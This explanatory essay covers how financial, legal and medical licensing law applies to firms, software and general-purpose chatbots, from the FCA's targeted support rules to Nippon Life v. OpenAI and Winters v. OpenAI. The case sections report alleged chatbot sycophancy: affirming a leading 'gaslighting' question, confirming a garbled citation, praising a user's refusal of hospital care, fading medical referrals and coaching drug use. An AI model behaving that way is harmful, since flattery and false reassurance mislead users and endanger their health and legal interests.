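A bank might notice, for example, that many of its customers have kept more than £10,000 in cash for years. It would first define the group it wants to help, perhaps people who have separate emergency savings and do not expect to need the money for at least five years, and decide what would exclude someone, such as expensive debt. It would then choose a suggestion suitable for the whole group, such as a diversified investment fund. Only after that could it match individual customers to the group and give them the suggestion.

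The bank assesses suitability when it designs the suggestion, not separately for each customer. The group of customers must be narrow enough for one suggestion to suit everyone in it, but the bank must not examine their circumstances as comprehensively as a conventional adviser would. It may make reasonable assumptions about the group, except about anything on which suitability depends.

A firm must not make a suggestion if it knows, or ought to know, that it may be unsuitable for the individual. *Targeted support*, by the law firm CMS, gives information volunteered by the customer as an example of how a firm might know. If the 58-year-old man mentioned his card debt, the bank could not then suggest the fund. Firms also cannot use targeted support to recommend a particular annuity, which converts savings into an income and is usually irreversible. The FCA thinks that choice needs more personal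 detail than a group can provide.

The FCA accepts that these suggestions would count as personal recommendations under the existing rules. It has created lighter duties for them rather than asking firms to reclassify them with a disclaimer. Firms are still responsible for designing suitable suggestions.

Firms must explain the nature and limits of the service. When they make a suggestion, they must tell the customer that they designed it for a group of people and describe what those people have in common. This description can work like a caveat. For example, a customer who is about to buy a house can see that a suggestion for people who can leave their money alone for five years does not suit her.

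The firm must also call the service "Targeted Support" in the message that contains the suggestion. The FCA added this requirement because its research found that many people may want to look into the service before acting. The FCA expects firms to direct customers to further help where appropriate. Firms must also disclose any difference in a product's cost when customers buy it through targeted support.

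### Objections to targeted support

Some respondents to the FCA's consultation feared that firms would use targeted support to sell their own products, including expensive ones. Firms can offer the service free and recover the cost from other parts of their business. Nearly a fifth of those who commented on charges thought this would favour large companies that both make and sell investments. The FCA acknowledged the advantage but argued that free support would reach more people and that existing rules require firms to provide fair value.

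The FCA had proposed that firms tell customers how the service is funded. A third of respondents objected that this would be hard to explain, and the FCA dropped the requirement. A customer who receives a free suggestion may therefore not realize that the firm expects to recover the cost elsewhere. That seems a significant omission, since she might treat the suggestion more cautiously if she knew.

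Respondents also disagreed about whether firms should always disclose the assumptions behind their suggestions. Of the 23 who addressed the issue, 17 wanted them to. The FCA decided that firms need to disclose them only where appropriate, because suitability must not depend on the assumptions.

Eight respondents noted that AI can tailor its answers to one person, whereas targeted support relies on grouping customers. The FCA replied that its rules focus on outcomes and should remain suitable as technology develops. This does not fully answer the objection, because customers who can talk freely to a bank's chatbot will mention debts, divorces and house purchases, any of which might make a ready-made suggestion unsuitable. The more they disclose, the more often the chatbot will have to withhold the suggestion or refer them to an adviser.

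### General-purpose chatbots outside the rules

In a March 2026 report on the limits of its powers, the FCA wrote that people who use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial decisions "aren't receiving regulated advice". They cannot currently take complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service or claim from the Financial Services Compensation Scheme. But a model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice probably does fall under the FCA's rules.

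This distinction depends on what a tool is for, whereas "presented as suitable" depends on how a recommendation appears to the person receiving it. If a general chatbot tells the man that a named bond fund suits someone who hopes to retire at 65, he sees much the same recommendation that a specialist tool might give. The FCA's stated reason is that general-purpose tools "aren't set up" to help with financial advice or decisions. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, argues that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny". A possible defence is that a company selling a general tool is not in the business of advising on investments. An American developer could also make this argument.

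Under the FCA's position, a bank needs permission to offer a customer a suggestion designed for a group, and must withhold it if the customer mentions a debt that makes it unsuitable. Oddly, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot has no such duty under the FCA's advice rules, even if the chatbot tailors its recommendation to everything a user has typed.

An FCA review led by executive director Sheldon Mills raised the issue again in July 2026. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Mills thought personal recommendations by chatbots could blur the boundary between guidance and advice, and that continuous, adaptive recommendations might start to resemble regulated advice. The review also found limited awareness that the usual protections do not cover these services. According to Scottish Financial News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*, research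 for the FCA found that more than a quarter of UK consumers already trust large language models for financial guidance. This figure does not measure how many people act on the answers.

Mills recommended that the FCA consider within three to six months whether to "secure and adapt" the limits of its powers. The law firm A&O Shearman says in *Report issued by the Mills Review* that the FCA will do so. The six months end in January 2027, and a limited search found no outcome by early December 2026.

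The same search found no statement from ASIC on whether general-purpose chatbots give personal advice, although one may exist. A developer could not safely assume that the FCA's distinction would work in Australia, where the answer depends on what a reasonable user might expect in the circumstances. Those circumstances would include both a notice that the chatbot gives only general information and the fact that the chatbot asked the man when he plans to retire.

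## Legal help from software: from Quicken Family Lawyer to Nippon Life v. OpenAI

American rules on the unauthorized practice of law depend first on who gave the advice, whereas financial regulators mostly look at what kind of recommendation a customer received. A non-lawyer can break the rules by advising someone on that person's own legal problem, even if the advice is free, careful and correct. Legislators wrote these rules with people in mind, and since the 1990s judges have had to decide whether a company can break them by selling software.

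### What counts as practising law

Each state has its own definition of practising law. In Texas, according to Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes § 81.101*, it means preparing court papers or managing a case for a client. It also covers advice and other services outside court that take legal skill or knowledge, such as preparing a will.

Someone who represents herself, a "pro se" litigant, needs no licence. Federal law has let people conduct their own cases since 1789. Licensing exists mainly to protect clients from bad representatives, and a pro se litigant has no client, so if she argues badly she mostly harms herself. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent. The court thought the rule protected the litigant against "the mistakes, the ignorance,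 and unskillfulness of pretenders".

People may lawfully use software to write their own wills, but this exemption does not cover those who help them. Techdirt's *Making A Will With Quicken WillMaker Is Unauthorized Practice Of Law?* describes an insurance agent who helped a client make a will by filling in the blanks in a computer program. A court found that the agent had practised law.

Results like this make critics suspect that lawyers are protecting their income. In an interview for *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use* (Bayles, 2026), the Stanford law professor David Engstrom accepts that bad legal services harm consumers but says that licensing can also become "a mechanism for protectionism".

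### Quicken Family Lawyer and the Texas disclaimer

Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program in which a Harvard law professor guided users through making wills, leases and other documents. Users answered questions, and the program used their answers to select forms and produce a completed document. PastPaperHero's *Unauthorized Practice of Law Comm. v. Parsons Tech., Inc*, a summary for students, notes that the program displayed a disclaimer on first use advising users to consult an attorney. Parsons nevertheless promised on the packaging that the program would tailor documents to the buyer's situation.

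A committee appointed by the Texas Supreme Court to enforce the licensing rules sued Parsons. In January 1999 a federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, held that the program broke the Texas statute and banned its sale in the state. As Casebriefs summarizes the ruling, even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill and knowledge. Judge Sanders gave the disclaimer little weight. It appeared only on the first use after installation, and the person who saw it might not be the one who later relied on the will.

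The Texas legislature reversed the result within months. Under its amendment, the practice of law does not include selling books, forms, software or similar products that "clearly and conspicuously" state that they are "not a substitute for the advice of an attorney". The amendment took effect immediately, and the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, vacated the injunction.

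Another bill that year, Duncan's *S.B. No. 764*, would have required a clear indication that nobody with a Texas law licence had prepared the product. The label that became law instead states what the form cannot replace, and neither label helps a buyer find out whether her will is valid.

The English and Australian judges in *Smith v Eric S Bush* and *Westpac* refused to let a notice override what the defendant had done, but Texas made the notice decisive. The same program, asking the same questions and choosing the same forms, became lawful to sell once it carried the required disclaimer. The amendment sensibly keeps cheap forms available to people who would otherwise have no will, and it sets out exactly what publishers must do. But the legislature did not require any evidence that buyers read the disclaimer or act differently because of it.

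The exemption might also cover a chatbot, because the text in LegalFix's *Section 81.101. Definition* includes software that a company distributes or displays through a website. But judges can still decide that services the statute does not list are the practice of law, and drafting a motion for one user's lawsuit looks more like a service than a product. New York's bill S7263 takes the opposite approach from Texas and would not let a chatbot's owner use a disclaimer as a defence.

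### Software that chose for the user: *In re Reynoso*

Jayson Reynoso paid for access to a website that prepared his bankruptcy papers. The company behind it, Frankfort Digital Services, advertised its program as an expert system that knew the law. Reynoso typed in his debts, income and property. The program assigned each item to an official schedule, chose his exemptions (the rules that let a bankrupt person keep some property) and added the legal citations. The trustee handling his bankruptcy noticed errors in the papers and learned that the program had prepared them.

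In *In re Reynoso* (2007), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Frankfort had practised law without a licence under California law. The judges reasoned that choosing exemptions takes legal judgment, even when a program does it, and so goes beyond the clerical work of typing up what a customer dictates. They also relied on Frankfort's presentation of the program as an expert. They limited their ruling to that combination and left open whether software alone could amount to the practice of law.

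A Missouri court also gave little weight to automation in *Janson v. LegalZoom*. Bayles reports that customers filled in an online questionnaire, software prepared the document, and employees who were not lawyers checked it. The judge let the customers' claim go ahead, writing that using a program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction".

On this reasoning, a chatbot that explains what bankruptcy exemptions are gives information. If it reads a user's list of belongings and tells her which exemptions to claim, it does much the same thing as Frankfort's program. The developer could still argue that Frankfort sold its program as a bankruptcy expert, whereas most chatbots are for general use.

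The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, avoided defining the practice of law when it acted against DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. Its final order, in early 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The order restricts what DoNotPay may advertise, and a competitor with more modest advertisements could give its users the same answers.

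### Free advice from volunteers: *Upsolve v. James*

If legal advice is speech, the First Amendment may limit how far a state can reserve it to lawyers. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers, including a pastor in the Bronx, to give New Yorkers free advice on filling in the state's simple form for answering debt-collection lawsuits. Many people who are sued over debts never respond and lose by default. Under New York's rules, such advice from non-lawyers is the unauthorized practice of law, so Upsolve sued the state's attorney general, Letitia James, before starting the program.

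In 2022 a trial judge barred the state from enforcing its rules against the programme because he thought they restricted speech based on its content. Such rules must pass strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few pass.

The Second Circuit vacated that injunction in September 2025. It agreed that the volunteers' advice was speech but held that the licensing rules were content-neutral, meaning they do not single out speech for its message. The rules therefore have to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires them to serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back to the trial court to apply that test and did not decide whether New York may stop the volunteers.

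The ruling gives states more room to regulate than a developer might expect from Justice White's opinion in *Lowe v. SEC*. White would have applied the stricter standard to a licensing rule when the speaker had not taken charge of a particular client's affairs. Upsolve's volunteers would advise particular people, as a chatbot does when a user describes her case. Their programme also covered only one form and included training, safeguards that most chatbots lack.

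### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*: the settlement and the question about gaslighting

On 4 March 2026 an insurer sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over help that ChatGPT had allegedly given one of its policyholders (Nippon Life Insurance Company of America, 2026). The dates and court orders in the complaint come from the public record of two earlier lawsuits, but what ChatGPT did is still only an allegation.

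Graciela Dela Torre had long-term disability insurance through her employer, Nippon Express USA. She filed a claim in July 2019 for carpal tunnel syndrome and tennis elbow. The insurer, Nippon Life, approved the claim but stopped paying in November 2021 because it considered her no longer disabled under the policy. She sued, and they settled on 2 January 2024. Nippon Life paid her, she released it from every claim connected with the policy, and the judge dismissed the case with prejudice, which normally prevents a plaintiff from suing over the same claim again.

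A year later Dela Torre wrote to her lawyer, Kevin Probst, that the settlement might rest on errors or missing documents and that she wanted to reopen the case. Probst replied on 7 January 2025 that nobody had left out key evidence, that she had signed a release, and that the case could not be reopened. According to Nippon, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT allegedly answered that she was, saying the reply invalidated her feelings, dismissed her perspective and deflected responsibility. Dela Torre then fired her lawyers.

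On this account, ChatGPT's first answer judged the tone of the lawyer's letter and gave no legal advice. The letter could have been brusque and still right about the release. Dela Torre apparently took the criticism of her lawyer's tone as a reason to distrust his legal advice, so the answer influenced her greatly in practice, though a legal disclaimer would hardly have fitted it. It might have helped to add that a dismissive reply can be legally correct and that another lawyer could check it.

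Nippon does not quote the conversation. Bayles found it unclear whether the insurer had obtained Dela Torre's chat history, although the detail suggests some inside knowledge. A person who asks whether she is being gaslighted invites a yes, and chatbots often give one. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid, told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that".

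### The later court papers

According to Nippon, Dela Torre then asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement, and it drafted a motion under Rule 60(b), which lets a federal judge reopen a case on limited grounds. In it, she argued that her former lawyers had pressured her into signing a blank signature page, and that she received the agreement late and found terms she had not known about. The rule allows one year from the dismissal for motions on the grounds she used. She entered her appearance in the case on 22 January 2025, with two days left. Probst's statement that the case could not be reopened was therefore slightly too strong, but the judge did deny the motion on 13 February, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

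The day before that ruling, she had filed a new lawsuit against two other companies, and in March she added Nippon as a defendant. Nippon says ChatGPT drafted both versions of the complaint and nearly everything that followed.

Published counts of her filings range from about four dozen to 66. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America lists 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices or statements in the first case after the motion to reopen. In the second case, it lists 44 motions, memoranda and similar requests, and 14 requests for judicial notice, which ask a judge to accept a fact without proof. One document appears in both lists for the second case, so the total across the two cases is 87. Houston Harbaugh's *When the Chatbot Reopens a Closed File* reports that Nippon's later brief put the number at over sixty.

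Some of these papers had little chance of success no matter who wrote them. The subpoena gave Nippon five days to hand over surveillance records and legal communications in a case that had ended a year earlier. After Nippon's lawyer had an accident and the judge gave him more time, Dela Torre demanded proof of the lawyer's injuries.

Nippon's evidence that ChatGPT wrote the papers is mostly circumstantial. Nippon points to their phrasing and to icons, such as a pair of scales, that also appear in ChatGPT's answers. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway* as a 2013 federal decision about employee benefits, and when Nippon's side asked ChatGPT about that case, it confirmed the false citation. Nippon says the case was invented, but Bayles found a real *Carr v. Gateway*, a 2011 Illinois Supreme Court decision about a consumer dispute. The citation was badly garbled, and someone without legal training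 would find that as hard to detect as a complete fabrication.

### The three claims and OpenAI's reply

Nippon wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and orders forbidding OpenAI to help Dela Torre or to practise law in Illinois. OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in May 2026. The table lists Nippon's claims alongside the main objections in OpenAI's motion, as summarised by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that represents insurers.

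| Claim | Nippon's argument | OpenAI's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference (wrongly inducing someone to break a contract) | Dela Torre told ChatGPT about the settlement, and it drafted the papers that broke it | Illinois bars such claims over conduct in an earlier lawsuit, and challenging a release does not breach it |
| Abuse of process (using court procedure for an improper purpose) | She filed papers to punish Nippon, and ChatGPT helped her | The claim needs a misused court power, such as an arrest or seizure, and not merely too many motions |
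| Unlicensed practice of law | ChatGPT gave an Illinois resident advice, research and court papers without a licence | ChatGPT is not a person, and only licensed lawyers can bring this claim |

OpenAI also relies on the litigation privilege, which protects statements made in court proceedings, and argues that ChatGPT cannot know or intend anything. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill". In the same motion, OpenAI called ChatGPT a research aid "that advances access to justice" and said users agree not to rely on it as a substitute for professional advice. Kalish thinks OpenAI wants the benefit of two conflicting positions. They are compatible in principle, since a law book can be useful without knowing anything. But a product that can draft a motion for one person's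 case is using something that works like legal skill, whatever happens inside it.

Nippon replied on 3 July that the defendant is OpenAI, which must answer for what its product does. It argued that intent requires only goal-directed conduct, and it later asked to cite OpenAI's description of the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face, which called them "hyperfocused" on a goal. That description does little to show that ChatGPT had the goal of getting Dela Torre to break a contract. Nippon also argued that OpenAI knew of the settlement because it monitors conversations, which is more relevant but also doubtful. The surveyors in *Smith* knew that buyers in general relied on them, but for this claim Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew of a particular contract. An automated system that scans for abuse may never have brought that contract to anyone's attention.

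Nippon's claims are also in tension, as Dela Torre pointed out in a notice to the court in July. Nippon portrays her as vengeful when it alleges abuse of process and as the victim of inducement when it alleges interference. American plaintiffs are allowed to argue inconsistent theories, but the facts in the complaint fit the first portrayal better. She allegedly showed ChatGPT Probst's reply four days after she told him that she wanted to reopen the settlement. ChatGPT may have encouraged her and made it far easier to file so much, but she already had the idea.

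Nippon's choice of statute may cause it trouble too. Kalish explains that Illinois has two relevant statutes. The Attorney Act, from the mid-1800s, forbids any "person" to practise law without a licence. The Corporation Practice of Law Prohibition Act of 1917, passed after companies had begun to compete with lawyers, bans corporations from providing legal services. The 1917 Act is the obvious one to use against a company, but Nippon sued only under the older Act. That lets OpenAI focus its argument on whether ChatGPT is a person, which would matter less under a law aimed at corporations.

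In July the judge put the motion to dismiss on hold while the court considered whether to reassign the case as related to Dela Torre's own lawsuits. Kalish described it as still pending on 9 October 2026, and a search in early December found no ruling.

### A tool, an unlicensed adviser or a defective product

OpenAI says Dela Torre represented herself, as the law allows, and used a tool to do it. A federal magistrate judge in Michigan took a similar view in February 2026, calling chatbots "tools, not persons" when he refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her AI queries. The same day, a New York judge held that a defendant's conversations with Anthropic's Claude were not privileged, because Claude is not a lawyer. Both rulings were about who may see a user's conversations, so neither settles who needs a licence to practise law.

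Treating ChatGPT as a tool explains why Dela Torre did nothing unlawful by consulting it, but doesn't protect OpenAI in the same way. Reynoso was also entitled to file for bankruptcy without a lawyer, and the Ninth Circuit still held Frankfort responsible for what its program chose for him.

Another reading treats the chatbot as an unlicensed adviser. In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) draws on *Togstad*, a Minnesota case in which the court held that a lawyer-client relationship forms when someone seeks and receives legal advice from a lawyer in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. By that standard, she thinks, a person who had assessed Dela Torre's situation and helped draft her filings would probably have been practising law without a licence. Kalish thinks a friend who had done this would clearly have been doing so. Pierga does not conclude the same about ChatGPT, because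 an algorithm produces its answers and courts have not yet clarified whether that matters.

This reading fits the drafting best, because preparing court papers is central to the work states reserve for lawyers. Its drawback is that licensing rules do not distinguish good advice from bad. If ChatGPT had told Dela Torre that Probst was right and her release was binding, that would also have been individual legal advice from a non-lawyer, so the injunction Nippon wants could forbid an answer that might have saved the company $300,000.

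Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* (2026), by the lawyer Eran Kahana, argues that the case is really about a defective product. A design is defective if it creates a foreseeable risk that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced. Kahana's alternative would refuse to give "tailored legal conclusions", state what information it lacks about the user's court and case, and undergo outside vetting before release. OpenAI added a ban on tailored legal advice to its terms, in October 2025 according to Nippon. Kahana dismisses the ban as a disclaimer that only shifts blame, and says a manufacturer cannot use a disclaimer to escape liability for a dangerous design.

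Kahana says that ChatGPT crossed the line when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer's advice was wrong. Nippon makes the narrower allegation that ChatGPT called the lawyer's letter manipulative. A program that refused only requests for legal conclusions might still have said that about the letter, and refusing to discuss the release would have left her mistake uncorrected.

Nippon's loss would also be hard to recover under product law because it consists of legal fees. Illinois generally does not let plaintiffs recover purely financial losses from a defective product through negligence or product liability claims. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* cites two March 2026 verdicts against Meta as encouraging, but those concerned harm to children and young users. Nippon did not plead a product claim, although its July brief borrows from product law.

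Even so, treating the chatbot as a product focuses on the behaviour that seems to have done the damage. A court could ask whether OpenAI could reasonably have built a chatbot that was less likely to agree with a leading question, or one that told users when a judge had already rejected their argument. Either change would let the chatbot keep answering legal questions, a middle course that the licensing claim doesn't offer a judge.

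### People who cannot afford a lawyer

Americans have a right to a lawyer if the government prosecutes them for a serious crime, but generally not if a landlord or bank sues them. The Legal Services Corporation reported in 2022 that the organizations it funds receive requests for help with 1.9 million problems a year and turn down half because of limited resources. Pierga reports that self-represented people brought 50% of new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. Many already use AI, and Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings.

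Engstrom argues that policymakers should compare a flawed chatbot with what these people would otherwise have, which is often nothing. Aubrie Souza of the National Center for State Courts, a research and consulting organization, replies that "access to bad legal help isn't really access to justice". They disagree about whether people who consult a chatbot win more often, settle on better terms or avoid mistakes. The figures establish that people need legal help and use chatbots for it, but they don't measure those outcomes.

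Mistakes can be expensive for the user. A Missouri appeals court ordered one self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal that cited invented cases. In January 2026, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, declined to punish a man it suspected of citing AI-invented cases, but reminded people who represent themselves that "accuracy and honesty matter".

Such filings also cost opponents money, and Product Law Perspective's *AI Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026) calls leniency towards them a subsidy that defendants pay for. Judges can already dismiss bad filings and fine the people who make them, but a fine may recover little from someone with no money. This is one reason an insurer might prefer to sue OpenAI.

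Dela Torre is an awkward example for both sides of this argument. Kahana describes her as "in practical terms, unrepresented", but she had a lawyer, who gave her a substantially correct answer within four days. The people Upsolve wanted to help had nobody to ask. An order stopping ChatGPT from giving legal help in Illinois would affect people like them far more than her, because a tenant with an eviction notice may need to know which box to tick and by what date.

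She often cannot learn that from general information. Tripp told Bayles about a group of experts who tried to write a fact sheet for people without lawyers on using AI. Their advice was either too general to help or so specific that it applied to hardly anyone. They instead wrote talking points for experts who might deal with these people and could adapt the guidance to each person.

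## Medical help from a general chatbot: Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor, says that following ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him. He sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. Unlike Nippon Life, which lost legal fees over advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave to someone else, Winters used the chatbot himself. Because he suffered a physical injury, he avoids the rule that often stops plaintiffs from recovering purely financial losses under product liability law.

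### From general questions to a recovery plan

The only detailed account of Winters's conversations with ChatGPT is Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers wrote and no court has tested. Winters, who is 55, fell ill in 2022 and felt that several doctors dismissed his symptoms. In 2024 he learned he had a bowel condition and chronic prostatitis. He began using ChatGPT that June, mostly to ask about geography, politics and the Bible. His health questions were general at first, such as whether his two conditions often occur together.

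On 16 October 2024 he asked GPT-4o why the top of his thigh went numb. It listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical attention and told him it was important to consult a healthcare provider. In February 2025 he asked whether a blood-test result was typical of his prostate condition. ChatGPT allegedly answered without a referral, asked whether the result was his own, and offered to help with a treatment plan for his symptoms. Westpac's callers had also got members to say what they wanted before recommending a transfer.

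On 4 June 2025 Winters suddenly felt dizzy at home and typed his blood pressure readings into ChatGPT. It allegedly told him which causes were likely and which it could rule out. Four days later a worse dizzy spell made him abandon a sermon. Church staff called an emergency crew, who examined him and said he appeared stable. He took leave and spent most of his time in a recliner because moving around made him feel faint.

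ChatGPT allegedly told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It wrote him a recovery plan and said he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". On 10 June he was too dizzy to walk and had to crawl to the bathroom. He sent ChatGPT a photograph from the floor showing how far away his recliner was. It explained how to get back to the chair but did not tell him to get medical help. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave".

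A couple of weeks before Winters collapsed, ChatGPT allegedly suggested that his condition would not count as serious until he had another eight to ten episodes. Hours before the collapse, he asked about tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT described it as "not something dangerous". On 13 July he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath. Doctors found a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had dysautonomia.

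An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that "ChatGPT is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care, according to Quartz. He pointed out that the terms of service include this warning, and said newer models are better at detecting when a user should see a professional.

### Warnings that fade

Winters alleges that ChatGPT referred him to professionals less often the longer he used it, and eventually stopped. His own evidence suggests that it still made a few referrals. In June 2025 it mentioned the option of discussing his fears with a neurologist, and it said that some medicines could help "with a skilled provider". But it followed the first remark with its own analysis and the second by saying that he could probably recover without medicine. These additions suggested that he didn't need to see anyone, so the referrals had little force.

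OpenAI's standing disclaimer, a small label, remained in place throughout. It said that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that users should check important information. But the model writes each referral as part of an answer and can leave it out, and it mostly stopped advising Winters to have someone examine him.

There are several possible reasons for this. A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, and ChatGPT's memory feature also draws on earlier conversations. Once these contain a diagnosis and a plan, the model may be more likely to continue the plan than to question it. A model can also use only a limited amount of text at once, so it may lose early warnings in a very long conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, according to *AI in Health Care*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

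However, Winters asked his questions over many months, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times in that period. It withdrew one update in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. His questions changed too, from what was causing a numb thigh to how to manage a condition that ChatGPT had already named. One way to separate these causes would be to put his later questions to the same version of the model in a new conversation. Outsiders can no longer easily do that because OpenAI has retired GPT-4o.

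The cause affects the remedy. If long conversations caused the problem, OpenAI could have the model reconsider its diagnosis from time to time, or repeat a referral when symptoms get worse. If an update caused it, OpenAI needs to test each new version before release.

### An early refusal in *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI*

The family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, had sued OpenAI in the same court in May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that Nelson started using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems, and that it refused to answer when he later asked about drugs. His family alleges that an updated model began coaching him in 2024, basing its suggestions on the experience he wanted, and that it recommended a dangerous combination on the day of the overdose. OpenAI replied that this version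 is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

Here the alleged change came with a new model rather than during a long conversation. The early refusals might have made matters worse, because a user who has seen ChatGPT refuse dangerous requests may assume that anything it does answer is safe.

CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a third suit, reported on 16 October 2026. David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington State, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death later that month, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule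 for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures.

None of these cases is close to trial. In February 2026 a judge grouped twelve earlier lawsuits against OpenAI for joint handling in San Francisco. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026), the order grouping them, paused arguments about whether the complaints state valid claims until the group had its own trial judge. ArentFox Schiff reports that Winters's case has joined the group. A limited search found no ruling on the merits of the Winters, Turner-Scott or Rosenthal suits by early December 2026.

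### Diagnosing and treating without a licence

CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports Winters's central argument that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine. Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it an offence to diagnose or treat a person's condition without a medical licence. A related section defines diagnosis as any attempt to establish whether someone has a disorder, by any method or device, whether or not anyone pays. Neither section makes an exception for a diagnosis that is called something else.

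If a chatbot tells the 74-year-old woman with the new blood-pressure tablet that dizziness is a common side effect, it gives her information about the drug. If it tells her that the tablet caused this morning's dizziness, it offers a diagnosis, and if it tells her to skip tonight's dose, it recommends treatment. The diagnosis would still be a diagnosis if the chatbot added "probably", though a more honest one.

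By this test, telling Winters that he had dysautonomia looks like a diagnosis. It is harder to say whether the law covers general-purpose software. Read literally, the law would also cover a mother who tells her son that he has a cold, so judges need some way to limit it. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*, suggests looking at the marketing, the user's experience and whether answers imply clinical authority. Holding out is a separate offence under section 2052, and it is the issue in Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly claimed to have licences.

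Winters cannot prosecute OpenAI, so he uses section 2052 to support a negligence claim. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law and so injured someone the law protects, in a way the law is meant to prevent. The defendant can then try to prove that it took reasonable care. Winters also relies on AB 489, which bans AI in California from implying that it has a health care licence. That law took effect in January 2026, almost six months after his embolism, so it is hard to see how OpenAI could have broken it in his case.

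New York's highest court rejected this use of licensing laws in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), holding that a patient could not use a chiropractor's missing medical licence as evidence of negligence. She had to prove that the treatment itself was careless. New York's legislature later changed the rule. California's presumption may spare Winters part of the burden of proving carelessness, but he must still show that the breach caused his injury.

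California does give disclosure some legal effect. Unlicensed practitioners of alternative medicine may treat clients if they explain in writing that they have no medical licence. But this exemption does not cover anyone who willfully diagnoses and treats a person in circumstances that create a risk of serious harm. Winters's lawyers say OpenAI does not qualify, although they wrote in the complaint, through a drafting error, that it did none of the things that would disqualify it.

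### "Intended use" and the FDA

State licensing law governs who may practise medicine, while federal law governs medical devices, which can include software. A product is generally a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer this intended use from the company's statements, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution. An app that examines photographs of moles and reports which ones look cancerous is for diagnosis, even if it is labelled "for education only".

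A company's knowledge of how people use its product is weaker evidence of what the company intends. Under a 2021 amendment, the FDA will not treat a company as intending an unapproved use of an authorized device solely because the company knows that doctors use the device that way. The amendment does not mention chatbots, but OpenAI could make a similar argument about people who ask a general chatbot medical questions.

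Congress excluded some "clinical decision support" software from the definition of a device in 2016. The software must meet four conditions.

| Condition | A chatbot answering a patient |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals from tests and sensors | Fails if it interprets an X-ray that the user uploads |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines | Usually meets this |
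| It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Fails, because the recommendation goes to the patient |
| The professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely mainly on the software | Fails, because no professional is involved |

The exclusion depends on a trained reader. If software recommends a treatment and shows the guideline behind it, a doctor can notice that the guideline does not fit her patient, but a patient may not realize that his breathlessness makes it irrelevant. The FDA warned in its 2022 guidance that even clinicians over-rely on automated suggestions, particularly when they have little time to check them.

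The FDA relaxed its guidance on software for clinicians in January 2026. It no longer plans to enforce device rules merely because software gives a doctor a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It did not extend the exclusion from device rules to software for patients. This limit protects people who cannot check an answer, but a developer may face more regulation for explaining a treatment to a patient who has no doctor than to a doctor.

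Under a separate policy, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against some software outside the exclusion, including programs that use a checklist of symptoms to list possible conditions and advise when to see a professional. GPT-4o's answer about the numb thigh was much like the output of such a program, but the recovery plan it allegedly wrote in June 2025 was different because it was based on a single condition and included instructions for Winters to manage it.

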